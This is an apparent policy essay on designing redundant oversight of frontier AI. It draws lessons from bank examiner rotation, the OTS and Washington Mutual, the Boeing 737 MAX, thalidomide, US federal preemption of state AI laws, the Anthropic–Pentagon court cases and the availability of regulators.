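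Banks where the gap between examiners was one standard deviation wider were also 40% more likely to end up in severe distress. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove that leniency caused the distress, but the link remained after they controlled for the possibility that complicated banks produce more disagreement of every kind.

They found little sign of corruption. State examiners were more lenient where states spent less on training and where unemployment was high, presumably because they worried about local jobs. Examiners were, if anything, stricter in states where they more often left for jobs in private finance, perhaps because they were more skilled. An AI agency in a ministry that promotes the technology industry could therefore be too lenient even if nobody had bribed it or offered its staff jobs.

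Before the rotation began, federal and state examiners both took part in each examination cycle. When they started to alternate, ratings became more lenient than at similar banks outside the scheme. Rotation reduced paperwork, as Congress intended, but it also left each bank without its stricter examiner half the time.

This is awkward for designers, because rotation is a common remedy for overseers growing too close to the companies they oversee. It may still help with that, since the study did not compare rotation with keeping one examiner permanently. But rotation works as a backup only if both examiners apply similar standards and the company cannot predict which one will come next. The Cyber Agency can test only four of the year's twelve models, so it could choose those four at random and test them alongside the Testing Office, instead of taking over every third one. This would give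 the government four direct comparisons a year. Agarwal and colleagues recommend "tripwires" that let the more distant regulator step in, especially in hard times and at large banks.

Comparisons are most useful when the public can see them. According to Government Executive's *When Interagency Conflict Is a Good Thing* (2018), the legal scholars Daniel Farber and Anne Joseph O'Connell argue that conflict between agencies can prevent groupthink and make decisions more legitimate. They point to arrangements that give one agency the right to comment on another's plans, as the Advisory Council on Historic Preservation does on federal projects that affect historic places. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) lists a stronger version, in which the agency that receives the advice must respond publicly.

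For AI, the two testing agencies could publish their separate conclusions and a short explanation of why they differ. This would discourage either agency from copying the other or quietly reversing its own findings. It could backfire, because a developer will quote whichever agency was milder, and agencies that dislike public disputes may settle their differences before either writes anything down. The agencies would also need their governments' permission to publish, which CAISI has not had since June 2026.

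### Choosing the most lenient supervisor

State-chartered banks in the rotation could not choose their next examiner, but a bank could get a different supervisor by changing its charter. The mortgage lender Countrywide did this in 2007, after its supervisors had been looking harder at how it valued property and had criticised a type of loan that let borrowers pay less than the interest they owed. Countrywide became a thrift, a type of savings bank, which moved it to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS).

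The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) depended on fees from the institutions it supervised, so it had a financial reason to attract and keep them. The largest was Washington Mutual, which failed in September 2008 with about $300 billion in assets, the biggest bank failure in American history. A congressional investigation largely blamed delays in corrective action caused by inconsistent oversight by the OTS and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The FDIC had reason to worry because it insured the bank's deposits, but the OTS resisted its involvement. Without a last-minute sale to JPMorgan Chase, the failure would have emptied the insurance fund. Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

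Camacho and Glicksman (2020), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, report that lawmakers and financial experts blamed excessive overlap for duplicated work, inconsistent treatment and a race to the bottom among regulators. Overlap is a misleading explanation for Countrywide, which escaped its old supervisors because the OTS replaced them. The company would have gained much less from the switch if its old supervisors had kept the power to act. Adding a second overseer creates a race to the bottom when a company needs approval from only one of the two, and requiring approval from both removes the reason for that race.

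Washington Mutual had two overseers with a stake in its safety: its primary regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). But the FDIC depended too much on the OTS's cooperation. A backup agency cannot make up for the primary regulator's leniency if it needs that regulator's permission to examine a bank or take action.

The White House Accord of September 2026 creates a similar incentive for AI companies, since each of the six signatories hires its own external auditor. An auditor known to be strict may get no clients. A government could instead assign auditors from an approved pool and pay them from a levy on all developers. Companies could then no longer choose their auditors, but auditors would still want to stay in the pool, so somebody would have to check that the pool's managers were not favouring lenient auditors.

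### The load on companies and agencies

More overseers also mean more forms, meetings and conflicting instructions. In *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability*, Schillemans and Bovens (2011) ask whether redundant accountability leads to overload, and trace the question to a dispute during the Second World War. Herman Finer wanted officials to answer to politicians through one clear hierarchy, with real punishments for misconduct. Carl Friedrich replied that government had become too large and complex for this, because officials now made much of the policy themselves. He wanted to add professional norms, a personal sense of responsibility and further forms of accountability to the hierarchy.

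Friedrich's argument is stronger for AI because ministers can rarely judge a technical test themselves, but Finer's worry about unclear command remains. In 2005 Jonathan Koppell coined "multiple accountabilities disorder" for organisations that try to satisfy incompatible demands and end up satisfying none. A testing institute might have one superior who wants it to publish everything, another who wants secrecy, and a third who wants quick approvals.

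Overlapping oversight also burdens the companies being overseen. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues studied partnerships between governments and private contractors in China. Contractors' compliance costs rose with bureaucratic redundancy, though not linearly, and projects with higher compliance costs were more likely to end in termination of the contract. The study measured what redundancy cost the contractors but not the mistakes it prevented, so it cannot show that there was too much redundancy. Having fewer jurisdictions or more centralised legislation weakened the effect. Centralised legislation is the better option for a designer who wants to keep several agencies, because they can share one rulebook without merging.

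American companies have similar complaints. Business Roundtable's *Overlapping Agency Jurisdiction* objects to repeated inspections and requests for data. The group represents large companies and has an obvious interest in lighter regulation, but an AI developer could easily face the same problem. Suppose the Testing Office needs a model for 20 days and the Cyber Agency needs it for 15. Taking turns would require 35 days, more than the 30 that the American framework allows. If they work at the same time, the developer's engineers have to answer two sets of questions together.

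Overlapping agencies also create coordination work for each other. If each pair needs its own data-sharing agreement, three agencies need three agreements and six need fifteen. Freeman and Rossi think coordination is usually worth this effort, and prefer it to merging agencies because it keeps the benefits of competition between them. The tools they discuss range from optional consultation to joint rules, and include requiring one agency to get another's consent. A designer should be wary of requiring consent, because it lets an agency meant as a backup block the other, and lets one slow agency delay both.

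Shared filings are the most direct way to reduce the load. The developer submits one technical file describing the model, its safeguards and the developer's own test results, and every authorised agency can read it. This avoids repeated questions while keeping every agency in place. But a file that only one office keeps is a single point of failure, like the imaginary commerce ministry's register, so each agency needs its own copy and a right to ask the developer for more information.

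Overseers also have to be careful about what they share with each other. In *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, Gailmard models several legislative overseers who can each spend resources investigating the same agency. Because they all learn what any one of them discovers, each has a reason to wait for another to investigate, and they may investigate less than they would all like. The two AI testers could avoid this by sharing the developer's file from the first day but withholding their findings from each other until both have submitted their reports. Each should still pass on evidence of immediate danger at once.

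## Dividing authority between agencies, levels of government and countries

Sharing files and comparing findings helps only if more than one body has the legal authority to act on them. A country can assign all AI oversight to one lead regulator or leave it to the regulators that already oversee medicine, banking and transport. It can let its states or provinces make rules alongside the national government. It can also assess foreign models itself or accept the assessment of the developer's home country.

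| Arrangement | Example | If the main body stops working | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lead regulator | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for American aircraft | The function stops unless another body has the legal power to act | One mistake or budget cut affects everything |
| Several sector regulators | Britain's approach to AI since 2023 | Other sectors carry on, but nobody covers the failed one | No regulator clearly answers for a general-purpose model |
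| National and state authority together | American consumer protection | States keep enforcing their own laws | Rules conflict, and states may lack experts |
| Several countries deciding separately | Aircraft and medicines | Other countries can still refuse the product | Countries may copy the first decision |

Having many sector regulators provides limited backup, because a bank supervisor, for example, cannot take over from a drug regulator. States and countries provide better backup for one another because each has broad powers, but only within its own territory.

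### One regulator or many

The best argument for a single regulator is that experts are scarce. Suppose a country has eight biologists who can judge whether a model would help somebody make a weapon, and a proper test takes a team of five. One agency employing all eight can run the test with three people to spare. If the country splits them evenly between two agencies so that each can back up the other, neither can run it.

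A single regulator can also act quickly when AI agents are already inside other people's computers, because it doesn't have to negotiate with other agencies over who goes first. If it fails, everybody knows whom to blame. Uniform rules also suit AI because a developer releases the same model in all fifty American states, and a model allowed by one state with lax rules can harm people in the others.

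Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, made the best-known case for polycentric governance. In the 1970s, when reformers wanted to merge small American police departments into large ones, her team compared the two. It found no large department that consistently did better at patrolling and answering calls than smaller departments serving similar neighbourhoods. Larger organisations had an advantage in specialised services such as crime laboratories.

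Having several centres of authority also lets governments try different rules and learn from the results. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York's new law gives them 72 hours. In a few years, comparing the reports could show whether the shorter deadline brings faster warnings or just less informative reports. With several centres, no single official can end oversight by declining to act, as the director of the National Security Agency could under the American review framework by declaring that no model is covered. A company also has more people to win over. According to Government Executive, Farber and O'Connell argue that interest groups find it harder to capture a policy area when two agencies have equal power over it.

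Ostrom did not think polycentric systems were always better, and her 2010 article on climate policy lists problems with them, including inconsistent rules, unreliable certificates, and polluters who move to places with weaker limits. The police research is also limited as a guide to AI for the same reason as Bendor's study of buses and trains. The public notices when a patrol is missing, but not when an AI regulator misses a danger.

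Ostrom's contrast between patrols and laboratories suggests dividing authority by function. Rost describes a similar principle, subsidiarity, under which authority belongs at the lowest level that can exercise it effectively. Testing for biological dangers belongs at the national level or above, because a state like Vermont cannot hire a team of weapons biologists. Taking whistleblowers' reports and suing companies that lie about their safeguards require only a few lawyers, so any state that has them can do both. A country loses little expertise by spreading these jobs widely, and a national government is more likely to neglect them than other jobs when it dislikes the findings.

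### The American fight over state AI laws

Since 2025 the United States has been arguing over *preemption*, when a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In November, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, as Alvarez (2025) reports in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. Congress passed the defence bill without preemption.

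President Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict.

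None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has argued at each step that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to preempt state law. Its argument is strong for the president, who cannot cancel a state's law by order. The FTC's authority is harder to judge, because an agency can preempt state law when Congress has given it that power.

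Federal pressure may influence state law even without a court ruling. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a law based mainly on consumer notices. The Center says the replacement dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits were not the only cause, since the governor had wanted changes from the start and the legislature had already postponed the act. Dependence on federal grants also makes a state less independent of Washington than its constitution implies.

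The most serious attempt at a statute was the draft Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. It would bar state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that in return the bill would create federal duties, including transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, along with independent organisations to verify companies' claims.

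The draft could displace three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). California's SB 53 was the first to take effect. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and the Illinois legislature passed its bill shortly before the draft appeared.

Supporters of preemption want to avoid what Trump called "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (quoted in Jung (2026), *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). They are partly right, because a developer whose model has just broken into a hospital's computers should not have to spend the first day working out which of fifty incident reports is due first. But most states don't require such a report, and the three state laws that do are similar.

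LawAI makes a stronger argument for a federal statute in a commentary on the draft. The government has been restraining frontier models with powers that nobody designed for that purpose, and the affected company gets no due process. That is a good reason for a federal law, but Congress could pass one without displacing the states' laws. Federal legislation and preemption are connected mainly by politics. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and Trahan said the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model was a reason to support a bill.

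The main resilience objection to preemption is that no state law would be in force as a backup if federal reporting later failed. When Trump revoked Biden's reporting duty in January 2025, no state had a similar one. SB 53 now supplies part of the same information under a law that no president can revoke. If Congress displaced that law for three years and the new federal reporting office lost its staff in the second year, nobody would receive reports until the preemption expired. Some critics also think the federal duties are too weak to justify preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the plan does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

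Opponents of preemption tend to exaggerate how much protection the states provide. States are a reasonable backup for receiving reports and punishing dishonesty, but not for finding out what a model can do, because no state tests frontier models. New York modelled the final version of its act on California's, so both laws are likely to miss the same dangers, such as a dangerous model that used too little computing power to count as a frontier model.

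### A federal minimum

Congress could also set a minimum that states may exceed. Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower than their first draft. It would stop states from placing new obligations on developers only in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses that use AI, and their protections for children. In November 2026 Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which any state law more protective than the federal one would survive. Democrats take over the House in January, and Broadband Breakfast reports that Obernolte and Trahan are rewriting the bill to protect stronger state rules.

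A federal minimum removes the worst risk of preemption, because a weak federal law can no longer replace a strong state one. It gives companies less uniformity, since they still have to follow the strictest state's law. Someone also has to decide which rule is "more protective". That is easy when comparing a 72-hour deadline with a 15-day one, but harder if federal law requires an auditor to keep its report secret so that attackers cannot learn about a model's weaknesses, while a state requires the auditor to publish it. Either rule might protect people better, and a court would have little basis for choosing between them.

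Congress could ease much of the dispute over preemption by separating writing the rule from enforcing it. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 overrides inconsistent state laws, but it lets state attorneys general sue under the federal law alongside the FTC. Companies have one main set of rules, and states can keep enforcing them if the FTC loses interest. An AI statute could copy this arrangement, and could also make preemption conditional, so that state laws come back into force if the federal office stops publishing its incident figures for, say, six months. Both devices would satisfy people who mainly worry about a patchwork of state laws, but not those who think the federal rule is too weak.

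### Keeping expertise outside the executive branch

State enforcement protects against a neglectful president only if the states can understand what they are enforcing. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that American AI policy relies too much on the executive branch for technical skill and oversight, and that the policy should work no matter who is in office.

The first is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill with support from both parties. It would cover an employee who reasonably believes that a model poses a substantial and specific danger, even if nobody has broken a law. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could go straight to a federal court if the department did not decide within 180 days. The court would then have *backstop authority*, a legal power to act when the body with first responsibility does not, with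 the 180-day limit as the trigger. Asterisk concedes that a hostile department could rush out a badly reasoned decision before the deadline. The provision also protects the employee rather than the public. Winning the lawsuit would not force anyone to test the model, which may already have a successor after six months.

The second remedy is to give institutions that now borrow technical experts their own. Congress had such experts in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and stopped funding in 1995. A proposal in Asterisk is to revive the office or build something like it. A more ambitious version would add a federally funded network, based at the FTC, of technical advisers for state attorneys general, state regulators and courts.

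The Office of Technology Assessment was outside the executive branch and had its own statute, but this did not protect it. Congress stopped funding the office without repealing the statute. A network at the FTC would have a different weakness, because the commission proposed in July 2026 to treat some state AI laws as preempted. The states would be relying on an opponent for their experts. The law could give the advisers separate funding and leadership, as proposed in Asterisk, but it would be simpler to put them in a university or an association that the states run.

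Asterisk also admits that spreading authority can slow a future administration trying to introduce good policy quickly, and that some state and congressional experiments will be unwise. It considers spreading authority too widely the safer mistake while AI is still new. That is convincing for its own proposals, because an adviser to Congress or a whistleblower with a lawyer cannot veto anything. A government can spread knowledge and the right to sue as widely as it likes without delaying an official who has to order a halt. The argument would be much less convincing for a plan that required several bodies to agree before anyone could act in an emergency.

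### Second judgements on an aircraft and a drug

When several countries judge the same product, the number of approvals can be a poor guide to its safety. Dozens of regulators cleared the Boeing 737 MAX, but few of them had examined it closely.

The country where an aircraft is designed certifies it first. Other countries then validate the certificate under agreements between governments, usually concentrating on features they consider new or important. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the work to Boeing's own employees. Boeing had added software that could push the nose down based on the reading of a single sensor. The FAA did not fully understand how much power the final version of the software had, and regulators who relied on its certificate had the same gap in their understanding.

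In October 2018 a MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. FAA analysts then estimated that the design could cause about fifteen more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157.

China grounded the aircraft the next day. The European Union and many other governments followed on 12 March, while the FAA said it had no basis for doing the same. On 13 March Canada grounded the MAX after its experts saw similarities in satellite data on the two flights. The FAA followed a few hours later.

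The regulators that had deferred to the FAA in 2017 overruled it in 2019, with much the same staff. By then they had evidence that neither Boeing nor the FAA had selected, because the crashes were public and a private company had tracked the flights. They also didn't need anyone's permission, since every country controls its own airspace, whereas fully checking the design in 2017 would have required years of work and a great deal of Boeing's data.

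China's independence from the FAA did not guarantee that it had good reasons for its decision. It acted on little technical evidence while it was in a trade dispute with the United States and developing a competing airliner. The decision turned out to be right, but a government could ban a foreign AI model on similar grounds and be wrong.

The regulators also acted independently in lifting the halt. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020. Europe's regulator cleared it in January 2021, after its own review. Like Canada's, it also let pilots switch off a false stall warning that might distract them in an emergency. China's airlines did not start flying the aircraft again until 2023.

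Thalidomide is the famous case in which one regulator was right when others were wrong. A West German company began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell it in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier.

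American law at the time let a drug go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey found the safety data inadequate and repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* that linked thalidomide to nerve damage. She then asked the company for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, which it did not have. The company complained to her superiors, who backed her. By the end of 1961 doctors in West Germany and Australia had connected the drug with severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where the company had given samples to doctors.

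Forty or more countries allowed thalidomide and the United States did not, but much of this apparent disagreement arose because many governments had nobody to review the drug. Neither Britain nor West Germany then required a public body to approve a new medicine as safe before its sale. Canada did review the drug, and approved it.

Kelsey's judgement was independent because she had the power to demand data, the training to see what was missing, a source of evidence that the company did not control, and superiors who resisted pressure. She was also lucky. She had no proof of birth defects when she held the drug back, and the delay saved American children by giving evidence from other countries time to arrive. The same caution harms patients when it delays a good drug. After Congress tightened the law in 1962, Americans often waited longer than Europeans for useful medicines.

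Both cases suggest that when a developer's home government has already passed an AI model, a foreign testing institute adds very little if it only reads that government's report and agrees. It adds much more if it runs its own tests, collects its own reports from users, and can keep the model out of its market. The European Commission comes closest to this position, because the AI Act lets it restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model in Europe without the US government's agreement.

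However, borders protect a country less well against AI than against aircraft. A country can keep a grounded airliner out of its airspace, but if Europe withdrew a model that was good at hacking, a criminal in another country could still use it to attack a European hospital. Separate national decisions protect people well from a product's faults but poorly from its misuse in other countries, which is the best reason to want international institutions too.

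### An international body or a network

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, draws on the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements to ask whether the world needs one organisation for AI. A central body would have more political weight than several small ones and would be cheaper to take part in, which matters most to poor countries that cannot send diplomats to a dozen forums. It could also make it harder for governments and companies to pick the most lenient forum, as a bank might pick its supervisor.

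Cihon and colleagues warned, however, that a central organisation can be slow and brittle. Strict rules also keep countries out, while loose rules accomplish little. They concluded that a well-designed body covering a coherent set of issues could help, but locking in a bad one could be worse than having none. They expected fragmentation to continue and wanted somebody to monitor whether the separate institutions were learning to coordinate.

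The World Trade Organization's appeals court was brittle because any one member could block the appointment of judges. The court could make binding rulings in disputes among more than 160 members. The United States blocked new appointments, and by December 2019 the court no longer had enough judges to hear a case. The European Union and some other members then agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration. This arrangement covers only the members that joined it, but they lost much less than the rest. They could partly replace the court because they had kept the power to make their own agreements.

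AI has an international network instead of a central organisation. Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. They dropped "safety" from the name, as the British and American institutes had already done with their own names.

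The network helps its members develop common methods and run joint tests, but it cannot demand a model from a developer or order anyone to stop. China, whose companies make the best open-weight models, is not a member. The first joint exercise used Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights anybody could download, so members did not need the developer's consent as they usually would.

In Cihon and colleagues' terms, the network has begun to coordinate without acquiring any authority. This is useful because institutes that already know each other's methods can compare results quickly, and nobody can disable the network with a single veto. But common methods can also give all ten members the same blind spots. The network would do more for resilience if its members agreed on how to report results but remained free to use different methods to get them.

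### When overseers disagree

A system with several centres of authority needs rules for settling disputes between them. In the early 1980s, two American agencies gave chocolate makers conflicting orders, according to Government Executive. The workplace safety agency wanted sound-absorbing material around noisy machines, and the FDA wanted stainless steel that would not contaminate the chocolate. A White House office had to decide. Farber and O'Connell describe four ways to resolve such conflicts: negotiation, a ruling from above, a vote, and a lawsuit. Congress chose a vote for financial rules, allowing two-thirds of a council of regulators to veto a regulation that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposes.

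Having a higher authority rule on a dispute is the quickest way to settle it, but the least suitable when the dispute is over whether the government itself has gone too far. Courts are better suited to deciding that question, but in 2026 two federal courts reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In early March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which excludes it from defence contracts. Hegseth relied on two statutes. Anthropic challenged his use of one, section 3252, in a trial court in California. All challenges under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go to the federal appeals court in Washington, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the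 Range of Activities* (2026) explains. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.

The courts disagreed from the beginning. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the first designation. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the second, weighing harm to "a single private company" against judicial interference during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The second designation, which remained in force, was the broader of the two, as Tannenbaum points out in *DoW and Anthropic Showdown Continues*, so Anthropic's victory in California helped the company less than it seemed to.

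Lin's final ruling in August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government's only support for its claim of risk was a four-page memorandum, which an official wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Two days after calling the company an unacceptable threat, the same official wrote that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. The government also backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access Claude once the Pentagon was running it, and conceded that the model was no riskier than any other opaque AI system.

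In September the appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Anthropic argued that the 2018 law was aimed at saboteurs and hostile states. The majority read it more broadly, to cover anyone who can restrict how a system works, and held that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". It also gave the Pentagon more deference on national security. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law covered only deliberate subversion by deceptive means, and warned that the majority's reading would make any supplier who enforces a contractual limit a security risk.

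In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes the serious argument that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty for the military if it reserves control over lawful uses. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, which Lin's ruling left it free to do, but a weaker reason to stop other contractors from using Claude. The appeals court's reading is therefore troubling for oversight, because it lets a government attach a damaging label to a developer for openly insisting on a safety limit.

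The two rulings can stand together because each concerns a different law. The Pentagon therefore needed only one of its two powers to survive, just as one agency's objection is enough under the rule that any one agency may block a model. The two courts also do not back each other up, since Lin cannot lift the designation under the 2018 law, however weak the evidence, and only the full appeals court or the Supreme Court can overturn the September decision. Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on 13 October, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in November. Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the rehearing, arguing in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

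A designer can avoid some of this by deciding in advance who may halt a model, who may lift the halt, and who settles a dispute between them. Suppose the imaginary Testing Office passes a model, and three days later the Cyber Agency finds that the model can break into hospital networks. Under the earlier rule for short halts, the Agency could stop the release for two weeks without asking the Office, just as Canada could ground the MAX without asking the FAA. The Agency should have to give written reasons on the day it acts, so that they don't come late, as the Pentagon's memorandum did. The developer should be able to appeal to one court, under one statute, with a deadline that makes the ruling come soon enough to be useful, since Anthropic waited more than six months for the appeals court's ruling.

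The Office should not be able to lift the Agency's halt by itself, because it approved the model and would be reviewing its own decision. If the two cannot agree within the two weeks, a small technical panel could decide factual questions, such as whether the model can break into the network, and leave questions about legal powers to the court.

The rules also have to cover what happens if the panel does nothing. Kelsey had to keep restarting a 60-day clock because the law treated a drug as approved if the FDA did not act in time, and Congress ended automatic approval in 1962. If a halt continued whenever the panel failed to act, a slow panel could keep a safe model off the market indefinitely. A compromise is to let the halt lapse if only one agency supports it and continue if both do. A minister who can replace the panel's members could still decide every dispute, so members need fixed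 terms, and removing one should require the consent of somebody outside the minister's control.

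## Planning the handover and recovery when an institution fails

A deadline can deal with a panel that fails to vote, but the country needs a longer plan for when a whole agency stops working. Somebody has to notice the failure, activate a substitute, keep the essential functions running, restore or replace the agency, and record what went wrong. Each step takes time, and making them faster can help nearly as much as adding another agency.

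Engineers measure this with *availability*, the share of time a component works. It equals the average time between a recovery and the next failure, divided by the sum of that time and the average recovery time. If the imaginary Testing Office runs for four years on average before something disables it, and restoring it takes a year, it is available 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%, of the time.

| Arrangement | Share of time the function is available |
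|---|---|
| One office, restored in a year | 80% |
| One office, restored in three months | 94% |
| Two independent offices, each restored in a year, with instant takeover | 96% |
| The same two offices, if takeover needs six months | 88% |
| Two independent offices, each restored in three months, with instant takeover | 99.7% |

Restoring a failed office in three months helps almost as much as founding a second one, and probably costs less. The second office achieves its 96% only if it can take over at once. If it first needs six months to hire staff and obtain models, half of every year-long outage is left uncovered, and the two offices do worse than a single office that recovers quickly.

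These averages don't show how long each outage lasts. An office that closes one day in five also has 80% availability, but it only works more slowly, whereas an office that closes for a whole year allows all twelve of that year's models to be released untested.

### Why a failed regulator is hard to notice

The failure of a testing agency can be hard to notice, because developers keep releasing models and most of them would be harmless with or without testing. Suppose that one model in fifty deserves a restriction and that developers release twelve models a year. Even a faultless agency would restrict nothing in 78% of years, so a year without restrictions is almost no evidence that the agency still works. People who know that it has stopped working may not say so, since a developer gains little by announcing that nobody examined its model, and a minister who cut the agency's budget has even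 less reason to mention it.

An agency can also stop doing part of its job while still accepting requests from the public. According to the Department of Labor, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) kept receiving complaints about dangerous workplaces during the government shutdown of autumn 2025 but did not process those that fell outside its emergency criteria. It had to work through the backlog afterwards. Workers whose complaints were set aside would have had no obvious sign of it.

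Computer engineers call it a *grey failure* when a component neither fully works nor fully fails. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) gives the example of a bank's credit-scoring model after the bank starts serving a new kind of customer. The model still scores every application on time, and its availability monitors show no fault, but more and more of its scores are wrong. A testing agency that issues its reports on time but uses last year's tests fails in the same way.

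A partial remedy is to make the agency show regularly that it is still working, as computers in a network do. Each month the Testing Office could publish how many models it received, how many it tested and how long the oldest has been waiting. A missing report would then be a sign of possible failure. The reports would not show whether the tests are any good, so somebody has to check that separately with exercises.

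### How long each function can be missing

British financial regulators require banks and other firms to name their important services and set an *impact tolerance* for each, meaning the most disruption that anyone could tolerate. As Shelby explains, the firm must also map what each service depends on and show that it could stay within the limit in a severe but plausible scenario. The rules apply to the firms rather than to the regulators, but a government could set the same kind of limit for its own overseers. For the imaginary country, the limits might look like this:

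| Oversight function | Longest acceptable interruption | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to emergencies | One hour | AI agents can move between computers faster than officials can arrange a meeting |
| Receiving urgent incident reports | One day | A report of imminent danger is useless in an unread inbox |
| Ordering a short halt | One day | Nobody can recall an open model after its release |
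| Gaining access and testing | One week | A 30-day review leaves little time to start again |
| Turning incidents into better tests | Three months | Old tests lose their value as models change |
| Setting standards | Six months | The existing standards stay in force |
| Imposing fines | One year | The company can still pay later |

These time limits are judgements, and a minister could reasonably dispute any of them, but they show what kind of backup each function needs. Only people already on duty can meet a limit of one hour, so emergency response needs two teams that both work every day. With a limit of six months, a government has time to appoint new people.

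Shelby's main criticism of impact tolerances is that limits on duration miss grey failures. Shelby argues that a firm should also decide in advance how inaccurate a service can become before it counts as having failed. For example, the Testing Office could count as out of action once it fails to flag more than a fifth of the models with known faults that outsiders have secretly added to its queue, even if it has met every deadline.

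### Triggers that start the handover

A limit is useful only if passing it triggers a response, and the simplest trigger is a deadline. The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would give the Labor Department 180 days to decide an AI whistleblower's complaint. After that, the worker could go to federal court unless someone shows that the worker caused the delay in bad faith. Either side could have a jury decide the case. A worker who wins would get the job back with double the lost pay, and no employment contract could force the dispute into arbitration first.

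The worker can tell from the date alone that the department has failed, so nobody has to declare it. This is the best feature of the design, because the officials responsible for a delay are unlikely to announce it.

The worker would probably need the trigger. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Region IX Whistleblower Protection Program Complaints Were Not Complete or Timely* (2020) examined 75 cases, nearly all from the region that includes California, where most of the leading AI developers have their headquarters. It found that 88% of the investigations overran their legal time limits, by an average of 634 days, and that 96% fell short on at least one essential element. Investigators there had about twice the national average caseload. The same office's *COVID-19* (2020) audited the handling of complaints during the pandemic and found that investigations were taking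 279 days on average, according to the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers' rights.

The department's whistleblower programme has since lost staff, falling from 145 full-time employees in 2023 to 114 in 2025 while complaints rose, according to the law firm Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*. The proposed budget for 2027 would move 38 of the 114 to a new office that handles every whistleblower law except the main workplace safety act. The office would handle 24 existing laws, and presumably an AI law as well.

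The bill borrows its procedure from an aviation whistleblower law, which would make it hard for a hostile department to block a worker's route to court by rushing a decision, the weakness that Asterisk concedes. Under that law, either side can object to the investigators' findings within 30 days and ask for a hearing, and the decision is then not final until the hearing is over and a further order has been issued. To block the route, the department would have to finish all of this within 180 days, which is very unlikely given its record. However, a worker who misses the 30-day deadline loses the route to court.

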